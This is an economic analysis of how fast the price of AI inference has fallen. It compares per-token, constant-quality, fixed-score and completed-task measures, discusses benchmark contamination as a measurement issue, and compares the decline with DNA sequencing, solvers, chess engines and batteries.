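Even a price per token combines several charges. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and tracks their prices, listed the smallest, Luna, at $1 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $6 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). The largest, Sol, cost five times as much for both. Customers who send the same text repeatedly pay 25% extra to store it, then 90% less for the repeats. To get a single price, analysts have to assume a mix of input and output tokens. Zhu (2026),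 in *The Price of Intelligence*, assumes three input tokens for every output token, which makes Luna's price $2.25 per million tokens. With an equal mix, it would be $3.50.

A hypothetical example shows how much the five prices can differ. In the first year, a firm uses model A, the only one on sale. In the second year, A becomes slightly cheaper and two new models appear. B is a small model that is as good as A. C is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers.

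| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per answer | Cost per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first year | $10 | 500 | $0.0050 | 50% |
| A, second year | $9 | 500 | $0.0045 | 50% |
| B, second year | $0.50 | 600 | $0.0003 | 50% |
| C, second year | $4 | 8,000 | $0.0320 | 90% |

The five prices change as follows:

- A's own price falls 10%.
- Tokens of A's quality become 4.7 times cheaper. In the second year they cost $9 from A or $0.50 from B, and a hedonic regression uses the geometric mean of the two, $2.12.
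- The cost of scoring 50% falls 17-fold, because B answers for $0.0003.
- The firm's average bill per question rises from $0.005 to about $0.016 if it sends half its questions to B and half to C.
- The cost of an answer from the best model rises 6.4-fold, from $0.005 to $0.032.

The firm pays at least 60% less per token, but its bill triples because C uses 16 times as many tokens as A. The firm also gets more right answers. If it can recognise a wrong answer and retry, and each attempt is independent, the expected cost of a right answer is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success, which is 1 cent for A in the first year and 3.6 cents for C. C is therefore worth buying only for questions that the cheaper models get wrong however many times the firm retries.

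### How reasoning tokens raise the bill

Providers charge for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) splits the cost of benchmark runs into question, reasoning and final answer. In runs with reasoning switched on, reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost, and for more than 99% with several frontier models.

Customers can usually choose a model's reasoning effort. On GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science exam, reasoning made up 76.7% of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high setting and 85.5% at the next setting up. If the questions and final answers cost the same in both runs, the total cost rose by about 60%. Extra effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

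*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, provides a real counterpart to the invented example. It compares models from before 2026 with models released since July 2026, on questions that both groups answered with full credit. The median cost of such an answer fell from 5.2 to 3.9 cents because cheaper models started to answer correctly. For any one question, though, a full-credit answer became more expensive, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell. The cost of reaching a given total score fell sharply over the same period.

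### Unchanged models and tokens at constant quality

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index of these prices fell at a log rate of 0.07, or about 7% a year. Providers sometimes cut the price of a model already on sale, as with the large cuts the newsletter Latent Space reported for the smaller GPT-5.6 models. But most improvement comes from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass. A matched-model index misses that improvement, as it did with Intel's processors.

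A hedonic index needs a measure of quality. Zhu estimated one from 4,605 scores that 782 models had obtained on 64 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a discrimination, a, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a model has capability θ and its score on the benchmark is s, then

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

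The method chooses the values of a, d and θ that best fit all the scores together, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Zhu then ran the kind of regression that Byrne and colleagues used for microprocessors, with capability in place of measured performance and a separate effect for each month. The price gradient (how much price rises with capability at a given moment) was falling, so Zhu estimated the index over 13-month windows.

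The index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, at a log rate of 0.07. Over the same period, the average capability of those models increased by 1.46 standard deviations, which was worth 0.58 a year at prevailing prices. Subtracting the 0.07 price rise from 0.58 gives the 0.51 decline, so all of the decline came from better models.

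The index fell in steps. Half of the total decline came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. From January to July 2026, the index's logarithm rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Seven months at the average rate of decline would have lowered it by 0.30, which is outside that interval, so the pause is unlikely to be due to chance.

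An OECD index fell somewhat faster over an earlier period. Adjusted for the characteristics of models and providers, it fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, according to Zhu. That is a log rate of 0.88 a year. The OECD index also covers more kinds of AI than Zhu's, which is limited to text and code.

### Early estimates of the cost at a fixed score

The first widely quoted rate came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 the only one was OpenAI's GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached the same score for $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, the price had fallen 62-fold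 since March 2023, or about 12-fold a year.

Appenzeller searched only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's Llama family, and other models may have been cheaper at times. The method also compares prices per token and does not account for how many tokens each model uses. That mattered little for MMLU in 2024, when most models gave short answers.

Cottier and other researchers at Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks in 2025. They used a well-known model's score as a threshold, listed each later model that matched or beat that score at a new lowest price, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and threshold.

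| Price per million tokens at GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large, February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI reports that prices in this series fell 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give about 27-fold. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above the first price, and ends at $0.08, below the last. The threshold is also very low. It is GPT-4's score of 33% on an exam with four options per question, only eight points better than guessing.

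The 900-fold rate is for GPT-4o's score on the same exam. It is based on four prices over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 63-fold. No price has fallen 900-fold in a year; the rate is an extrapolation of the seven-month decline to twelve months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The lowest rate, 9-fold, is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, and is based on 18 months of prices.

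A separate analysis on the forum LessWrong, *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, measured the full cost of a test run instead of the price per token. One of its two benchmarks, WeirdML, has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which models write code and revise it after feedback. Matching GPT-4's result from June 2023 cost about $0.60 with GPT-4 and $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B, a later open-weight model. Halving every two months means a 64-fold fall each year, which is well inside Epoch AI's range.

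### Counting the tokens

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens that each model had used on a benchmark. This gave the cost of running the whole test. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond. They kept only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. They then fitted

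ln P = β0 + β1 × ln(S / (1 − S)) + β2 × t + error

where P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the score and t is time in years. Transforming the score allows for the fact that gains become harder near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β2 is the yearly change in log cost at a given score.

The cost at a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, was similar but much less certain, because it rests on only 21 prices. The rates were almost halved when Gundlach and colleagues included models off the frontier. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring.

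These rates are well below most of Cottier's. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to counting tokens, covering a later period that omits the industry's first years, and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) also counts tokens. It uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, it takes the cheapest way of reaching that score, which could be a different model, the same model with less reasoning, or a lower cap on tokens. The 13-fold yearly fall is the average since 2023.

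The main measure is the cost of scoring at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics benchmarks and 7- to 10-fold on the game puzzles. Some declines were uneven. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Figures from before 2023 are extrapolations, so the data give three years of direct evidence and only rougher evidence that the decline began earlier.

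Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with two OpenAI models. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of $0.30 a question. They probably mean o3-mini, a smaller version that OpenAI released on the date they give. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall by their calculation. This is an extreme case, since at 13-fold a year the cost would have fallen about 40-fold in that time.

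Luna seems to have become so cheap by answering doctoral-level questions with almost no written reasoning. At its launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 67 tokens, or about 50 words, even if the question is free. Thirty cents would have bought 50,000 tokens. If the calculation uses a later, lower price, Luna's answers could have been longer.

### Contaminated benchmarks

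Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make costs appear to fall faster than they do. A small, cheap model trained on the test questions can reach a score that once required a large model without being as capable on new questions. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers could easily train on MMLU, by accident or on purpose.

Zhu examined how much this could affect a price index. The capability scale links older and newer models through ten anchor benchmarks on which both have scores. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves. The planned test for contamination compared models released before and after a benchmark became public, but seven of the ten anchors were public before nearly every model in the data was released.

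Zhu therefore relied on a planned second test, which compared models by year of release. Two models with the same overall capability should do about equally well on a given benchmark, regardless of release year. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way failed because their results depended on the year of release. This is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, since models from different years also differ in other ways.

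Zhu then removed the six suspect benchmarks and rebuilt the scale. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new order. The price index changed much more. The size of the change depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's estimated capability, and there were three treatments:

| Treatment of uncertain capability | Log rate with all ten anchors | Log rate without the six |
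|---|---|---|
| Use random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average of models first priced in the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The index slowed sharply under the last two treatments, by 0.40 and 0.51. With random draws, which Zhu had chosen in advance, it slowed by 0.17, and the interval for that change includes zero. Random draws blur the differences between models. This weakens the measured link between capability and price, so the suspect benchmarks can distort it less.

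A hedonic index can change this much while the ranking of models stays the same because it uses the distances between models on the capability scale. Suppose two models sell for $1 and $4 per million tokens. If the scale puts them one unit apart, each unit of capability multiplies the price by 4. If it puts them two units apart, each unit multiplies the price by 2. If next year's models are one unit better on either scale and cost the same as this year's, the quality-adjusted price falls 4-fold on the first scale and 2-fold on the second.

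If the estimates are treated as exact, removing the six benchmarks barely changed the gain in capability over the period (from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations) but lowered the median price gradient from 1.00 to 0.48. A decline of 0.34 to 0.38 a year is still about five times as fast as the matched-model rate, but two of the three intervals include zero. Zhu used the same audit to choose which benchmarks to remove, so the exercise measures how much the index depends on them and cannot confirm that they are contaminated.

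### The price of a completed task

Buyers care most about the price of finished work, but the evidence on it is the weakest. *The Price of Progress* reports that Erol and other researchers found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024. But answering a benchmark question correctly is a simple kind of task. As a reader commented on Roodman and Bye's summary, open-ended work also needs retries, software to check the output and a person to approve it. These don't necessarily become cheaper when tokens do.

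Zhu tried to build a price index for completed tasks by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79, and a third fell by 0.48. All three intervals include zero, so the data do not establish whether the price rose or fell. Zhu also withdrew a result on this question that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

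The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply each count to every earlier month. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count, and the index can't detect changes in how many tokens a model uses over its life.

For the same reason, Zhu says the data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold result. Epoch AI's estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each score, and 87 models were the cheapest at some point between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu had prices per task for only 14 of them. If each month that a model was the cheapest is counted separately, the overlap is 54 out of 578. Zhu's index omits most of the cheapest models, so it cannot show how fast the lowest cost fell, and the lack of a decline in it is not evidence against Epoch AI's result.

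### The best available model

The cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year in the data that Gundlach and colleagues collected. It rose because developers made their models larger and had them reason at greater length. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark. Prices per token did not cause the increase. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

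Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore reflects higher spending. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores improved over time, first overall and then with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast at constant cost. The difference was much smaller for competition mathematics and fixing software bugs.

The last few points of a score are the most expensive. On *Razavi-Bench*, 150 answers cost less than $3 at a score of about 88% and about $8 at 95%. The top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20. Each extra point therefore cost roughly 70 cents between 88% and 95%, and nearly $6 above that. The most expensive models, recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, cost more than twice as much as the top scorer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Models could reliably answer nearly two thirds of the questions for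 about a cent each.

### Why the rates differ

| Price | Source | Period | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, per token | Zhu | 2025–2026 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Constant quality, per token | Zhu | 2025–2026 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Constant quality, per token | OECD | 2023–2025 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Fixed score, per token | Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Fixed score, per token | Epoch AI | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900 | 2.2 to 6.8 |
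| Fixed score, whole test | *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Fixed score, whole test | Roodman | 2023–2026 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Completed task | Zhu | 2025–2026 | not established | not established |
| Best model, whole test | *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | 3 to 18 times dearer | −1.1 to −2.9 |

Following the cheapest model instead of the average explains only part of the gap between 0.51 and 2.6. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a minimum capability, which is close to what the fixed-score studies do. That price fell at a log rate of 0.46 a year when the minimum was the median capability of January 2025, and 0.84 when it was the 75th percentile. The faster rate means the price fell only 2.3-fold a year.

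The number of tokens per answer probably accounts for much of the rest, and its effect may have changed direction. In 2024, the newest models reasoned at length, so studies that tracked only token prices overstated how much the cost of an answer fell. By 2026, models such as Luna could match an earlier reasoning model with a very short answer. An index of token prices, such as Zhu's, does not include that saving.

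The average rate of decline also depends on which scores are included. Costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, so the average will be higher for recently reached scores than for old ones.

Timing may explain why Zhu found no fall in 2026 while Epoch AI found large ones. OpenAI released Luna on 9 July, and new models sometimes enter Zhu's data a month after launch, so the index may have missed Luna. Extending the index to August raises its log rate to 0.73. But Zhu took the August prices from a different source, and the 203 models with prices in both months showed a median change of zero. The increase therefore mostly reflects the change of source, and Zhu ended the main index in July.

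Finally, Zhu's main index weights unused and popular models equally. Usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers, were available for 56 models in 2025. For these models, the hedonic index fell at a log rate of 1.94 unweighted and 3.07 weighted by tokens bought, or annual factors of about 7 and 22. The matched-model index for the same models rose. The hedonic rates are close to the fixed-score estimates, which suggests that an index covering only popular models would have fallen much faster than Zhu's. But these rates come from one marketplace and one year.

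## Comparing AI inference with earlier technologies on equal terms

Roodman and Bye compared the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score with the cost declines of four older technologies. They calculated that AI became cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These ratios agree with the historical record, but three of them compare a service with an input, and all four compare a three-year record with much longer ones. On more equal terms, the cost of AI still fell faster, by a factor of about two or less over the closest technologies.

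### What "18 times faster" means

The published figures are ratios of log rates, as the battery record confirms. According to TechSpot, the cost of lithium batteries fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of 0.14 a year. AI's rate of 2.57 is 18 times that, so the cost of AI falls as far in one year as the cost of batteries did in 18.

| Technology | Ratio | Implied log rate | Implied yearly fall | Log rate from other records |
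|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 0.59 (NHGRI, 2001–2022) |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% | 0.47 (Nordhaus, 1945–2006) |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | about 0.11 (Way and colleagues) |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.05 | 5% | |

The sequencing ratio depends most on which record is used. Using the Santa Fe series, which has a log rate of 0.84, would reduce the ratio from four to three. That series takes one genome cost a year, from September or October, and adjusts it for inflation with the US GDP deflator, according to Our World in Data's *Costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2026).

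TechSpot also points out that the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. Both cut-offs probably make AI's lead look smaller than it is, because computing costs fell more slowly from the mid-2010s and electricity stopped getting much cheaper once fuel made up a larger share of its cost.

### Inputs and services

A kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, a kilowatt-hour of electricity and a computation are all inputs, which people buy to drive a car, light a room or run a program. A correct answer to an exam question is closer to a finished service. The cost of a service can fall much faster than the price of its inputs. British lighting, for example, became nearly 12,000 times cheaper while energy became only about 10 times cheaper. Roodman and Bye's comparison of AI with electricity is therefore between something close to a service and an input.

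Computing power from AI chips, the main input to AI inference, became cheaper at a log rate of 0.40 from 2023 to 2025. This is slightly slower than the 0.43 implied for computing up to 2001, so AI has no lead on this measure. Sequencing is the fairest of the four comparisons because reading a genome to a fixed standard is a service, as AI inference is, though a doctor still has to pay someone to interpret the result.

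Cheaper chips explain only a small part of a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI inference. Much of the rest comes from better models, which are software. It is therefore fairer to compare AI inference with older software that did a fixed job on ever cheaper hardware.

### Solving a fixed problem

Airlines, factories and power grid operators use programs called solvers to find the cheapest plan that satisfies many constraints. In mixed-integer problems, some quantities, such as the number of aircraft, must be whole numbers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracks successive versions of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on 1,892 such problems. The solvers' speed on identical hardware doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a log rate of 0.64 per year.

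*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that software alone brought a 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015, a log rate of 0.57 a year. Hardware became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015, a rate of 0.60. The two gains multiply to about 450 billion, and their log rates add up to 1.17, or a factor of 3.2 a year. The hardware figure measures speed, and a faster machine may cost more. Using Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of computation fell at a rate of 0.61 a year from 1995 to 2006 instead gives almost the same total.

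The cost of solving a fixed optimisation problem therefore fell about threefold a year for two decades, and AI's log rate is 2.2 times as high. Three details complicate the comparison:

- The tests stopped each solver after a maximum time. This made the weakest early solvers look better than they were, so the true speedup was probably larger.
- The figures leave out licence fees, whereas the price of AI includes whatever margin the developer charges.
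- Optimisation is an extreme case. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* describes it as the related field with the most measured progress in algorithms over the period.

Many other algorithms improved more slowly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews the evidence, including a survey in which only 30% to 43% of algorithms outpaced hardware on problems of size one million. It also describes an experiment on SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better chips. This means the cost of solving a fixed SAT problem fell about twice as fast as the cost of computing, measured on a log scale.

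Progress in optimisation has slowed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates the combined speedup from software and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Over 20 to 25 years, that is a log rate of 0.3 to 0.7 per year. The estimate leaves out problems that the old solvers never finished, because nobody can calculate a speedup for them.

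Software can also improve in jumps. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports an almost tenfold speedup from one release. That release added cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any valid one. If the release took a year and the earlier trend was 0.6, the break statistic is at most 3.6, only slightly above the cut-off of 3.

### Playing chess at a fixed strength

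Chess has an unusually clear measure of quality, the Elo rating, which predicts how often one player will beat another. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports an experiment that reduced the computation available to Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, until it played at Kasparov's rating of about 2850. At that level it needed 68 million instructions per second, which an ordinary desktop chip from 1994 could supply.

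The experimenter estimated that better software had cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is a log rate of 0.24 to 0.36 a year over the 19 years from Deep Blue to Stockfish 8. Good desktop chips went from 70 million instructions per second in 1994 to about 100 billion in the 2010s, which adds 0.3 to 0.4 a year if such chips cost about the same throughout. The cost of Kasparov-level chess therefore fell at a combined log rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the program had a gigabyte of memory in the test, which was almost unheard of on a 1994 machine.

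The result for chess depends on which standard of play is held fixed. *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion, describes a contest in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time. Measured at modern strength, software therefore improved more than 1,000-fold in 15 years, a continuously compounded rate of at least 0.46 a year. Extra computation adds less and less to a program's rating, so an old program may need an enormous amount to reach modern strength. A modern program needs less computation to match an old one, but the saving is a much smaller factor.

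The cost at a fixed score is like the second case because it records the price of matching an older result with newer models, so the slower chess figure is the right one to compare with AI. The share of progress credited to algorithms is less useful for this comparison because it grows with the length of the period. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 50% to 70% of the rating gain over eight years to algorithms.

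| Service | Period | Log rate | How many times faster AI fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer optimisation | 1991–2015 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Mixed-integer optimisation | early 2000s to 2026 | 0.3–0.7 | 4–9 |
| Chess at Kasparov's strength | 1990s–2010s | 0.5–0.7 | 4–5 |
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 2.57 | |

A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary suggested that AI prices may have fallen partly because investors have been willing to fund large losses, which lets AI companies subsidise customers. In the reader's view, the other technologies had no comparable backing. Subsidies could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. The difference between 2.57 and 1.17 a year adds up to a factor of more than 60 over three years. For subsidies to explain all of that, AI companies that covered their costs in 2023 would now have to charge about one sixtieth of what each answer costs them.

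### Fast years compared with fast years

AI's direct record covers three years, while NHGRI's record of sequencing costs covers more than twenty, including a decade when those costs fell fairly slowly. Comparing AI with the fastest years of other technologies gives a different result.

| Price and period | Years | Log rate | How many times faster AI fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, October 2007 to October 2009 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.1 |
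| Genome, October 2007 to October 2011 | 4 | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| Genome, whole record | 21 | 0.59 | 4.4 |
| Penicillin, 1943 to 1946 | about 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Computation, 1985 to 1995 | 10 | 0.74 | 3.5 |

Cost per genome is a better measure of sequencing than cost per base, because it allows for the extra coverage that the new machines needed. Measured per base, though, the cost of sequencing fell faster than that of AI inference. A megabase cost $397 in October 2007 and about 78 cents two years later, based on a genome cost of $70,333 at a coverage of 30. That 500-fold fall is a log rate of 3.1 per year, above AI's 2.57.

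Using only sequencing's fastest years favours sequencing, because nobody has selected AI's fastest years in the same way. AI prices may have fallen faster in one recent year than the cost of a genome did in its fastest year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a post by a neuroscience software company, uses Artificial Analysis's measured cost per task and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. That is a log rate of 3.4, against 3.0 for the genome. Each figure covers a single year, so neither is a good guide to a trend.

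The cost of reaching a benchmark score also falls more slowly as the score ages. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. They describe the later decline as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages. In annual log rates, 1.5 against 4.3, it is little more than a third as fast.

They suggest that a developer who reaches a new level first can charge a premium until competition removes it. The first price for a new score would then resemble the price of the solar cells on Vanguard I, whose buyer had no alternative. Two years after a model first reaches a score, the cost of achieving that score is falling about 1.3 times as fast as the cost of a fixed optimisation problem fell from 1991 to 2015. Most of AI's lead over the best software comparator therefore comes from the first two years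 after a score is reached.

### How fast output has grown

The learning test requires r, the log rate of price decline, and g, the log rate of growth in cumulative output. For AI, the price studies give an approximate r, but g is harder to find because direct figures on the industry's total token output are scarce.

The best available proxies measure hardware and spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an estimate from November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also reports fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's spending on computing.

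The estimated learning rate depends heavily on the assumed growth in output:

| Yearly growth in cumulative output | Learning rate with a 13-fold price fall | Implied yearly change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 69% | falls 65% |
| 10-fold | 54% | falls 23% |
| 13-fold | 50% | none |
| 50-fold | 37% | grows 3.8-fold |

The last column shows that the first two rows cannot be right. Spending equals price times quantity, so if output grew tenfold a year while the unit price fell 13-fold, buyers would spend 10/13 as much each year as the year before. Spending on AI has instead grown rapidly.

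The error comes from mixing units. Suppose that a company sells 1 trillion tokens in one year at $10 per million, and 4 trillion the next year at the same price. Its new model needs only a thirteenth as many tokens for the same answer. There are three ways to calculate a learning rate, assuming that the pattern has held for years:

- In raw tokens, the price has not changed and output has grown fourfold, so the learning rate is zero.
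- In answers of fixed quality, the price has fallen 13-fold and output has grown 52-fold, so the learning rate is 36%.
- With the price per answer and output in raw tokens, the learning rate is 72%.

The 72% is meaningless because it counts the better model as a fall in price but not as a rise in output. Raw token counts can also exaggerate output. If a new model writes 16 times as many tokens for an answer that is no better, the token count grows 16-fold although customers get no more answers.

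The 4.6-fold growth in capacity has the same limitation as a count of raw tokens. It rests on chip performance and chip sales, so it leaves out the gains from better models. A measure that matches a quality-adjusted price is total spending divided by that price. If spending grows at a log rate of s, output grows at r + s, and the learning rate becomes

1 − 2^(−r/(r + s))

With steady growth, the learning rate can exceed 50% only if buyers spend less each year (negative s). AI inference therefore cannot pass the learning test while spending on it keeps growing, however fast its price falls.

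If inference spending grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's computing bill, the learning rate is 36%. Spending on AI chips grew about 2.7-fold a year between early 2023 and late 2025, which gives 39%. Both are close to the 38% for DRAM. These estimates are rough because both proxies include spending on training, and Anthropic is only one company. Prices fell much faster for AI than for DRAM mainly because AI's cumulative output, in units of fixed quality, doubled about every two months, while DRAM's doubled in a little over a year. These output figures depend on the same price decline, so the learning rate is not evidence that producing more AI output made it cheaper.

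### AI prices under the three tests

Farmer and Lafond's line relating speed to noise gives a K of 1.97 for a price that falls 13-fold a year. With three years of data, the standard error is 1.14. Subtracting two standard errors from 2.57, the natural log of 13, leaves 0.29. The speed test has a cut-off of 0.25, so the price at a fixed score passes only narrowly.

This result is fragile because the line comes from technologies whose log rates never exceeded 0.84. If AI prices were half as noisy as the line predicts, the margin would be 1.4 and AI would easily pass the test. If fast years tend to follow fast years, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the standard error would be up to 1.4 times as large and AI would fail.

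The line also requires a record of at least about 2.3 years, however fast the price falls. When prices fall fast, K is about 0.76 times the log rate, so two standard errors exceed the rate itself on any shorter record. This excludes Epoch AI's 900-fold rate, which comes from seven months of prices, and several of the other estimates.

Zhu's index of token prices at constant quality shows how much a rate calculated from a short record depends on its endpoints. Starting the index one month later, in February 2025, lowers the log rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period cannot support a forecast.

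Testing for a break requires a trend from before the fall. Developers first sold access to large language models widely in late 2021, so a doctoral-level answer from a machine has no earlier price, just as penicillin had no market price in 1940. One could treat AI as continuing an older curve, but the result then depends on which curve. A 13-fold yearly fall for three years has a break statistic of about 9 when compared with the long-run cost of computation, but 2.4, which is below the cut-off, when compared with the cost of solving a fixed optimisation problem from 1991 to 2015.

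The table applies the three tests to each way of measuring AI prices. The learning rates assume that spending grows fourfold a year.

| Price | Log rate | Years of data | Speed | Break | Learning rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, per token (Zhu) | 0.07 | 1.5 | no | none visible | no (3%) |
| Constant quality, per token (Zhu) | 0.51 | 1.5 | too short to tell | no earlier trend | no (17%) |
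| Constant quality, per token (OECD) | 0.88 | 1.8 | too short to tell | no earlier trend | no (24%) |
| Fixed score, per token (Appenzeller) | 2.3 | 3 | barely yes | no earlier trend | no (35%) |
| Fixed score, whole test (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.6–2.3 | 1.6 | too short to tell | no earlier trend | no (31–35%) |
| Fixed score, whole test (Roodman) | 2.57 | 3 | narrowly yes | no earlier trend | no (36%) |
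| Fixed capability, per task (CatalystNeuro) | 3.4 | 1 | too short to tell | no earlier trend | no (39%) |
| Completed task (Zhu) | not established | 1.3 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Best available model, whole test (*The Price of Progress*) | −1.1 to −2.9 | 1.6 | no, the cost rose | no | no |

More years of data would settle some of these cases. A 13-fold yearly fall sustained for five years would have a margin of 0.80 in the speed test, far above the cut-off. Roodman and Bye believe that the decline has already lasted that long, but their evidence from before 2023 is coarser. Zhu's slower rate of 0.51 would have to continue for about ten years to pass the test.

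## Why AI inference became cheaper, and whether the fall will last

A 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score combines savings that can recur every year with savings a company can make only once. Better algorithms have lowered the cost of a given result about threefold a year, and cheaper chips have lowered it roughly another 1.4-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from competition, which soon cuts the premium developers charge for a new capability.

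### Where the cost of a token comes from

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, a chip fetches the model's parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained in a 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong that both kinds of work grow in proportion to the number of parameters in use. Fetching is the bottleneck, according to PitchBook's investment research note *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026). Providers can therefore save money by using fewer parameters for the same quality or by spending less on each one.

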